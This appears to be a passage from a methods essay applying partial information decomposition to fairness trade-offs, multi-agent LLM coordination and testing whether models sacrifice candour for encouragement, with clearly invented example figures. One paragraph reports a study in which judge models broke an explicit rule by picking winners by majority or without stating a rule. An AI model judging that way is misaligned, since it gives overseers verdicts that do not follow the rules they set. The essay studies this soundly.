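*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) examines three common definitions of fairness. If a model decides whom to hire, Z is again gender and Ŷ is the decision, but Y is now the true outcome, whether the candidate is suitable.

- Statistical parity requires I(Z;Ŷ) = 0, so the decision reveals nothing about gender.
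- Equalized odds requires I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = 0, so among equally suitable candidates, the decision reveals nothing about gender.
- Predictive parity requires I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = 0, so a decision to hire says as much about a man's suitability as about a woman's.

With gender as the target and the decision and the outcome as sources, the gaps from these three goals share atoms:

I(Z;Ŷ) = U1 + R

I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = U1 + S

I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = U2 + S

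U1 is the information about gender that only the decision gives, and U2 is the information that only the true outcome gives. Hamman and Dutta describe a pure case of each atom:

| Hiring rule | Suitability and gender | Statistical parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap | Atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire all the men and no women | Unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 | U1 |
| Hire exactly the suitable candidates | Match 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | R |
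| Hire suitable men and unsuitable women | Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 1 | S |
| Toss a coin | Match 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | U2 |

The impossibility comes from a fourth quantity, I(Z;Y) = U2 + R, which measures how closely gender and suitability are related in the data. No hiring rule can change it. If it is above zero and no atom is negative, at least one of R and U2 must be above zero. R is part of the statistical parity gap and U2 is part of the predictive parity gap, so those two goals cannot both be met. Changing the model can only move this information from one gap to the other.

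The Adult data show this movement. Gender and income share 0.037 bits. Whichever fairness penalty Hamman and Dutta used in training, R and U2 added up to that amount, apart from rounding. With a penalty for violating predictive parity alone, R was 0.026 and U2 was 0.011. With penalties for all three goals, R, U1 and S fell to zero and U2 rose to 0.037. Statistical parity and equalized odds then held perfectly, but predictive parity failed by the full 0.037 bits. A model that made the same prediction for everyone would produce the same figures, so the atoms alone do not show whether the penalties left a useful model.

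The impossibility does not depend on PID. The chain rule, which says how mutual information adds up over several variables, gives

I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ|Y).

The left side is the sum of the statistical parity and predictive parity gaps. The last term cannot be negative, so the two gaps must add up to at least I(Z;Y). *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) derives the conflict this way. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (Hertweck and Räz, 2021) also uses the chain rule and, as Hamman and Dutta acknowledge, shows that a model can improve on some of the criteria together.

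Hamman and Dutta's more detailed results follow from the same equation. For example, if equalized odds holds, the other two gaps add up to exactly I(Z;Y), so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. PID also shows where the gaps overlap, such as the part of the equalized odds gap that would also violate statistical parity. This helps explain a conflict, but ordinary mutual information is enough to prove that one exists.

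### Which values could be stated this way

PID suits these fairness goals because each requires some information quantity to be zero. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the atoms, so they can't distinguish a bias towards men from an equal bias towards women. This does no harm for fairness, because both biases are violations, but it matters for candour, because obedience and defiance also have the same atoms.

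Some values for text do have the right form. Confidentiality can require that a reply carry no information about a secret. Impartiality can require that the substance of an answer to a given question not depend on the user's politics. A rule against flattery can require the model to find the same flaws in a story whether or not the user claims to have written it.

Riedl and Rosas describe a method from privacy research that combines a goal of this kind with usefulness. It finds the most information that a message can give about a target while giving none about certain protected variables. Suppose two colleagues each vote yes or no in secret, with both votes equally likely, and a manager asks whether both voted yes. The answer has 0.811 bits of entropy. A model could tell the manager whether the votes matched, which reveals neither vote. If they differed, the manager knows that the answer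 is no, and if they matched, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The message gives 0.311 bits about the answer on average, and no message that protects both votes can give more. However, a colleague who hears the message can work out the other's vote from their own.

The same conflict as in hiring arises when a model gives feedback on stories and a developer wants it to be even-handed. Suppose 80% of beginners' stories have a plot hole, compared with 40% of experienced writers' stories, and the model comments on equally many stories from each group. To avoid discouraging beginners, the developer might want them to hear about plot holes no more often than other writers do, which is statistical parity. The developer might also want the comment "there is a plot hole" to be equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. The writer's experience and the presence of a plot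 hole share 0.125 bits of information, so the gaps from the two kinds of parity must add up to at least 0.125 bits.

To report holes in 60% of stories from each group, for example, the model would have to miss real holes in 20 of every 100 beginners' stories and invent holes in 20 of every 100 stories by experienced writers. The developer can prove from the stories alone that this trade-off is unavoidable.

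Even so, these conditions cover only part of candour. A model that reports a hole exactly when there isn't one satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, because it misleads both groups equally. A model that never mentions holes satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. Such conditions can require a model to treat people alike, but not to tell them the truth. They suit encouragement even less, because no independence condition can guarantee that a reply contains something encouraging.

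### A guessing game for groups of agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses PID to study cooperation between agents. Ten language-model agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and do not know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

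The game is hard because a sensible strategy for one agent fails when everyone uses it. Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents start at 25 and keep moving to the midpoint of the remaining range, their totals are always multiples of ten, so they end up switching between 130 and 140. To succeed, they have to guess different numbers, such as three guessing 13 and seven guessing 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The plain instructions explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. The second set added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told the agents to consider what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

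The main PID measure uses two agents' current guesses as the sources and both agents' next guesses as the target. Before calculating it, Riedl subtracts an equal share of the hidden target from each guess and sorts the results into a high half and a low half, so each agent has only two possible states. A group's synergy is the median over all 45 pairs of agents. A second measure tests whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. A third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error.

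Riedl compares the results with shuffled data. One control swaps guesses between agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another reorders short blocks of rounds, which disrupts temporal patterns. Further checks use three bins instead of two, and subtract either a linear trend or the behaviour of simple agents that mechanically follow the midpoint strategy.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. The measures of coordination did, but not always in the same direction:

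| Measure | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs, two bins | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pair synergy, three bins, linear trend removed (p) | 0.0004 | below 0.0001 | 0.991 |
| Pair synergy, three bins, midpoint strategy removed (p) | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Three agents predict the group's next error (p) | 0.974 | 0.846 | below 0.0001 |

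Riedl considers the midpoint comparison the stricter test and concludes that only the agents told to think about others complement each other in a way that serves the goal. The last row supports this conclusion. But the second and third rows give opposite results, so which groups appear synergistic depends on what one subtracts first.

The choice of redundancy measure also matters. Riedl uses I_min and checks the results with MMI. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each one's next guess depends only on its own last guess. In the extreme case this is the two-bit copy, for which both measures give a full bit of synergy. Reordering blocks of rounds also weakens each agent's dependence on its own last guess, so agents like these could exceed the shuffled control without coordinating. BROJA would give no synergy in this case.

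To find out whether coordination helps, Riedl tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success. Neither did on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27, and vice versa. Riedl interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as complementary roles, and argues that a group needs both.

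The result fits a plausible idea about teamwork, but the evidence for it is thin. Ten rounds contain only nine steps from one round to the next, while the rule of thumb from Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 64 samples. Taking the median over many pairs and correcting for bias help, but the pairs share the same nine steps. Riedl randomly assigned the instructions, not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, so something else about a group could have affected both those amounts and the group's success. A separate analysis of whether the third set of instructions improved success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

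Redundancy is also a doubtful sign of agreement on the goal. When ten agents move up and down in lockstep, their guesses are highly redundant because each one predicts all the others' next guesses. But moving in lockstep also keeps a group switching between 130 and 140.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, groups with personas succeeded most often (75%), but this was the only condition for that model where synergy between pairs was not significant (p = 0.193). Groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 5.5% to 14% of the time, although at least 80% of these groups contained agents with measurably different habits.

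### Should claims of synergy rest on PID?

Riedl and Rosas build a general argument on this study and two others. They point out that AI researchers use "synergy" for several things, including interactions between parts of a network, the advantage of a team over its members, and the benefit of pairing a person with an AI. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. As a minimum standard, they propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

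Their example of people working with an AI shows how to support such a claim without estimating every atom. They argue that the AI has almost no unique information to contribute on questions it could not answer alone. Redundancy must also be small when people found the questions hard too. People still did better with the AI's help on questions it couldn't solve, and Riedl and Rosas attribute the improvement to synergy.

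The exclusive-or example used the same reasoning for two value specifications. But Riedl and Rosas also count synergy when the AI merely prompts people to use knowledge they already had. A reply could therefore show synergy without reconciling the two values in a new way, because the second specification triggered a behavior the model already had.

Riedl and Rosas answer four objections. The first is that simpler measures, such as ordinary mutual information, are good enough. They would keep these measures but argue that PID is needed to explain what the measures capture, since a single number can mix redundancy with synergy. The second is that O-information, a summary of the balance between redundancy and synergy, is easier to compute. They welcome it as an estimate but say that interpreting it still requires PID's vocabulary. The third is that other mathematical tools already describe interactions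 among many parts. They reply that those tools can detect an interaction but not identify what kind of information it carries. The fourth is that networks, teams of agents and human-AI pairs are too different to share a theory. They treat this as an open question to be settled by experiments.

The first two answers support PID mainly as a way of thinking. It is useful for that because researchers who use it have to name the sources and the target. But a way of thinking is not enough to determine whether a particular model sacrificed a value, and Riedl and Rosas say that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure.

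Their reporting guidelines are stricter than much current practice. Under these guidelines, researchers should report a second redundancy measure from a different family that can disagree with the first, and check their software on simple cases with known answers. MMI and BROJA give different answers on one of those cases. The guessing game would not fully meet the guidelines, because I_min and MMI agree about agents that ignore each other.

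Laban and colleagues found that language models do worse when the instructions for a task arrive over several turns of a conversation instead of all at once. Riedl and Rosas also conjecture that splitting the instructions disrupts synergistic information, because the model no longer processes them together, and predict that the loss will be greatest on tasks that depend on combining them. If they are right, placing the candour and encouragement specifications far apart should most harm the features of the reply that depend on both. They propose an experiment on split instructions but have not run it.

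### What carries over to value specifications

The equations hold for any three variables, so they also apply to experiments on values, but the atoms mean something different there. In the fairness studies, gender is the target, the model's decision is a source, and unique information in the decision is a fault. In an experiment on values, the specifications are the sources and the reply is the target. A model that follows both specifications on separate features has only unique information under BROJA, so the fairness interpretation would wrongly treat its compliance as a fault.

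The proof that a trade-off is unavoidable carries over only when both values are independence conditions on the same variables, as with even-handed feedback. It relies on the data fixing I(Z;Y) regardless of what the model does. No such fixed quantity links candour and encouragement as the two specifications define them, and a reply can satisfy both by pointing out the plot hole and praising the dialogue.

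Hamman and Dutta's comparison of local and global totals is still helpful here, although a client in federated learning corresponds to a context in which the model works, such as a type of text, rather than a value. Suppose a model follows the encouragement specification for stories and does the opposite for poems. Over equal numbers of stories and poems, the specification carries no information about the reply, but it carries 1 bit once the type of text is known. An analyst who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that the model had ignored the specification.

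Agents are even less like values, because they act repeatedly, respond to feedback and can settle into different roles. A specification is fixed text and cannot adjust to another specification, so Riedl's interpretation of the atoms has no obvious counterpart for two specifications in a prompt.

The design of the guessing game is more useful than its interpretation. Riedl assigned instructions at random, measured success independently of the atoms, and then tested whether the atoms predicted success. An experiment on values could do the same, but success would be harder to define. In the guessing game, adding up the ten guesses shows whether the group hit its target. A reply to a beginner has to reach two pass marks, and someone has to judge whether it reaches each one.

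## Designing a test that can separate the two

### Three ways to choose the variables

The question a decomposition answers depends on which variables the experimenter treats as sources and which as the target. For values, there are three natural choices:

| Sources | Target | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each specification is in the prompt | A feature of the reply | Do the specifications change the reply, separately or in combination? |
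| The reply's score on each value | A person's overall verdict | How does this person weigh the values? |
| Parts of the reply | Whether the reply meets one value | Which passages make the reply meet that value? |

Only the top row concerns what a model does with its instructions. It also has a practical advantage, because the experimenter controls the sources and can intervene by switching a specification on or off. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) explains that *higher-order dependence* in observed data does not identify a mechanism without further assumptions or an intervention.

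The middle row is about the reader. One reader might approve a reply only if it is both candid and encouraging, so the verdict is the AND of the two scores. Another might approve every candid reply, so all the information about the verdict is unique to candour. The atoms differ between these two readers even if both saw the same replies.

Overall verdicts can also rest on an unstated rule. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six judge models exact comparisons of two replies on five criteria. A reply could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, the judge had to withhold a verdict. The judges handled every clear case correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, where each reply was better on at least one criterion. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same reply after the replies swapped places,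 and it always chose the one that most criteria favoured, although the instructions forbade deciding by majority. Models that reason before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But when the instructions did not say how to settle conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating its own rule in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Pan and colleagues found a different problem with human raters. When they applied the same rule to a rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of comparisons, compared with 28.8% when they used the average of other raters' scores. So anyone who wants to know how a person weighs candour against encouragement needs the scores and the verdict from the same person. Collecting the separate scores and applying the pass marks openly is a safer way to find out whether a model met both values.

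The bottom row resembles the study by Goodall and colleagues, which used two premises as the sources and a claim as the target. With value specifications, the sources might be the opening and closing of a reply, and the target whether the reply is encouraging. If either passage alone could make the reply encouraging, some of the information would be redundant. The result cannot show a trade-off because the target contains only one value, but repeating the analysis for candour would show whether the same passages serve both values.

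### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below uses specifications as sources. Researchers have used most of its parts separately, but nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on value specifications.

The experimenter takes 125 stories by beginners and writes four prompts for each: one with neither specification, one with only candour, one with only encouragement and one with both. Nothing else should differ. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) changes only the opening instruction for each input, so any change in behaviour can be traced to the instruction. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) runs each of its 50 tasks under all six conditions, so an unusually hard task doesn't count against only one of them. Neutral text of the same length can replace a missing specification, and a coin toss can decide which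 comes first when both are present. Running the 500 prompts in random order switches each specification on and off at random from one prompt to the next, while every story still appears with every combination.

The number of combinations in this design doubles with each added specification, so ten specifications have 1,024. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five changes to the design of language models and runs 16 of the 32 combinations. Running only some of the combinations causes aliasing, which means that the chosen runs cannot distinguish some effects from others. Suppose an experimenter has three specifications, one of which is candour, and runs only the four combinations in which an odd number are on. Whenever candour is on, the other two are either both on or both off, and whenever candour is off, exactly one of them is on. The experimenter then cannot separate the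 effect of candour from the interaction between the other two.

Judges next score every reply on both values, including any that the prompt did not mention. Each judge should see the criteria for only one value, should not see the specifications in the prompt, and should not be the model that wrote the reply. *Imperative Interference* (2026) acknowledges that in 7 of its 22 tests the model under study was its own judge. The experimenter should fix the pass marks in advance. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) counts a constraint as satisfied at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a joint satisfaction rate alongside the separate rates.

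The main results are joint success and the loss for each value. Joint success is the share of replies that pass the checks for both values when the prompt contains both specifications. The loss for a value is its pass rate when the prompt contains only its own specification, minus its pass rate when the prompt contains both.

Only after reporting these should the experimenter decompose anything. The decomposition should be done separately for each context, such as first drafts and final drafts, and under at least two definitions. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, provide a good way to choose the definitions. If no atom is negative, redundancy has to lie between two limits:

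max(0, C) ≤ R ≤ min(I(V1;Y), I(V2;Y)),

where C is co-information. The upper limit is MMI. The lower limit is also a definition, under which redundancy and synergy never occur together. Calculating the atoms at both limits gives the range for every definition without negative atoms, so a conclusion that holds across the range does not depend on choosing among them.

The results also need to be compared with those from shuffled data. Shuffling each story's four replies among its four prompts breaks the link between replies and specifications but preserves the differences between stories.

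### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Two models each meet candour in 90% of replies when the prompt contains only the candour specification, and encouragement in 90% when it contains only the encouragement specification. With both specifications, they do very differently:

| | Meets candour | Meets encouragement | Meets both | Loss of candour | Loss of encouragement |
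|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model one | 88% | 87% | 80% | 2 points | 3 points |
| Model two | 50% | 50% | 2% | 40 points | 40 points |

Model one almost always meets both values, candour and encouragement. Model two meets only candour in 48% of replies, only encouragement in another 48%, both in 2% and neither in 2%. If its successes on the two values were independent, it would meet both in 25% of replies, so it seems to be trading one value for the other. With 125 stories, the standard error of the joint success rate is about 4 points for model one and 1 point for model two, so the scores are enough to tell the models apart without any information theory.

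They can also show how much another value changes for each gain. Chen and Shen divide the average change in another value by the size of the gain in the value they are promoting. This ratio keeps the sign of the change, which their tax measure removes. Suppose both models meet each value in 10% of replies when its specification is missing, whether or not the other specification is present. Adding the encouragement specification to a prompt that already asks for candour raises model two's encouragement by 40 points and lowers its candour by 40, a ratio of −1. For model one, encouragement rises by 77 points and candour falls by 2, a ratio of about −0.03.

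Now take the two specifications as sources and the candour verdict, pass or fail, as the target. Across all definitions without negative atoms, the results in bits are:

| | Total | R | Unique to candour | Unique to encouragement | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model one | 0.516 | 0 | 0.515 | 0 | 0 |
| Model two | 0.369 | 0 to 0.030 | 0.266 to 0.296 | 0 to 0.030 | 0.043 to 0.073 |

Model two has more synergy, even though it is the one that sacrifices values. The synergy arises because the encouragement specification has an effect only when the candour specification is present, and that effect is harmful.

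The encouragement specification could also make a model more candid. A third model might be candid in 50% of replies with the candour specification alone, 90% with both specifications and 10% without the candour specification. Swapping "on" and "off" for the encouragement specification turns these results into model two's, so the two models have the same atoms, even though encouragement reduces candour in model two and increases it in model three.

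Ordinary mutual information could point to a feature of the replies that the judges have overlooked, and splitting it into atoms would add little. Suppose model one rewrites the beginner's dialogue in 40% of replies to prompts with both specifications, and never otherwise. Neither judge scores this, so the pass rates stay the same. If the experimenter groups similar replies and the rewritten ones form their own group, the two specifications together carry 0.23 bits about whether a reply belongs to it, and each alone carries 0.11. That would be a good reason to read the replies in that group. The synergy, however, could be anything from 0.01 to 0.12 bits depending on the definition, even though the rewriting happens only when both specifications are present.

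### Decomposition or regression

The usual statistical tool for this kind of experiment is a regression with an interaction term. If p is the probability that a reply passes for candour, and V1 and V2 are 1 when the candour and encouragement specifications are present and 0 otherwise, a logistic regression has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b1 V1 + b2 V2 + c V1 V2.

The left side is the log odds of passing. The coefficient c measures how much the effect of one specification changes when the other is added. It is −0.20 for model one, −2.20 for model two and +2.20 for model three. In percentage points, the same interactions are −2, −40 and +40. The regression therefore distinguishes negative interactions from positive ones, which no decomposition in the table can do.

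The interaction in percentage points is also easier to estimate than co-information. With 125 replies for each combination, its standard error is 5 or 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish model two's interaction from zero, but not model one's. Estimates of information measures are also biased. With 500 replies and three yes-or-no variables, a formula from Van Santen and colleagues puts the bias in co-information at about −0.0014 bits. Model one's true co-information is only −0.0003 bits, so an uncorrected estimate would be mostly bias.

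A model can show synergy without interaction, although people often treat the two as the same thing. Suppose a model suggests a remedy for the plot hole in 10% of replies with neither specification, 50% with either one alone and 90% with both. Each specification adds 40 percentage points regardless of the other, and the effects also add exactly in log odds, so the regression finds no interaction on either scale. Synergy is still at least 0.028 bits under every definition without negative atoms, and 0.147 bits under MMI.

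*Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) shows that two uncorrelated sources with purely linear effects on a Gaussian target always have more synergy than redundancy. The logarithm in the definition of information causes this excess, which disappears if one measures the reduction in variance instead. It also disappears for the remedy, where each specification explains 0.04 of the variance and the two together explain 0.08. In simulations by Van Santen and colleagues, MMI indicated synergy in 86% of cases where the log odds were exactly additive.

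Van Santen and colleagues also use an information measure that does match the regression. They construct the most random distribution that keeps the relationship between every pair of variables, and measure how far the real distribution departs from it. For a yes-or-no target, if every combination of outcomes is possible, this departure is zero exactly when the log odds are additive. A standard likelihood-ratio test can show whether the departure is larger than chance would produce. For a pass or fail on candour, the measure and the regression's interaction term therefore detect the same interaction, but only the regression shows whether it helps or harms.

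Regression also has a weakness, because whether it finds an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose a model suggests a remedy in 1% of replies with neither specification, 10% with either one alone and 55% with both. The effects are additive in log odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. In percentage points there is one, because adding the two separate effects would predict only 19% with both. Percentage points are the natural choice for a developer who wants to know how many beginners will receive a worse reply. They also avoid the infinite log odds that arise when a pass rate is 0% or 100%.

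The main reason to use regression is that it directly estimates how much candour is lost when the prompt also asks for encouragement, and how uncertain that estimate is, which is what the developer wants to know. Information measures are still useful, mainly because they can detect changes that nobody thought to score or that leave the average score the same. Suppose every reply scores 8 for candour without the encouragement specification, and with it half score 7 and half score 9. The average is still 8, but the specification carries a full bit of information about the score. If the pass mark is 6, every reply still passes, so this kind of dependence need not mean that any value is less well satisfied.

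The case for information measures gets stronger as the number of values grows. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated random systems and fitted models to them that allow only pairwise interactions. These models reproduced averages and covariances to within about 1% but underestimated synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables. A regression on ten specifications has 120 possible three-way interactions, and few experimenters would include them.

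Two things weaken this argument. The systems were simulated, and Liardi, Rosas and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether real ones are equally synergistic. They also show that O-information can never indicate more redundancy than synergy when several independent causes affect one outcome. Two specifications that are switched separately are independent causes, so finding more synergy than redundancy in their effects would not be a discovery.

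Some methods fall between the two. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) defines redundancy and synergy by how much a variable reduces a regression's error. This avoids the false alarm in the remedy example but still doesn't account for direction. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over the sets of other words that might already be in the prompt. In model two, the candour specification adds 60 points of candour on average by this measure, but only 40 when the encouragement specification is already present.

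An experimenter can also use both information decomposition and regression. Riedl did this with groups of agents, adding regressions that did not require sorting the guesses into bins and so could fail in different ways from the decomposition. For value specifications, an experimenter could also simulate data from a regression without an interaction term and use it as the null model when testing for a combined effect.

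### Searching for a reply that meets both

Model two's scores show a trade-off but not whether it was forced. The model could give the same replies in either case, and every atom calculated from them would then be the same too. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to look for replies that the model did not give.

The experimenter starts with the stories on which model two failed. Because the prompts are matched, model one has already replied to the same stories, and if any of its replies passes on both values, that story did not force the trade-off. Model two might still be unable to write such a reply, so the experimenter next samples it repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2% chance of meeting both values, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. The experimenter can also show the model its failed reply with the judges' objections and ask for a revision, or ask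 a skilled editor to write one within the same length limit.

A long search also finds replies that the judges pass by mistake, so a person, or judges that took no part in the search, should confirm every success. If the judges wrongly pass 1% of failing replies, there is a 63% chance that they will pass at least one of 100 failing replies.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. After 100 failures on one story, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3%. That bound applies only to the model and the way of prompting it that were tested, so a different prompt might succeed right away.

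The uncertainty disappears when the experimenter can list every option. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) studies housing recommendations in which the user sets limits such as budget, number of bedrooms and commute. Because the candidate homes are known, a program can check whether any meets every limit and measure in natural units how much worse the recommended home is than the best one available. A similar test for candour and encouragement would give the model sets of prepared comments on a story, which people have already scored, and ask it to choose one from each set. Half the sets would include a comment that passes on both values, so a failure would be avoidable in those sets and forced in the rest.
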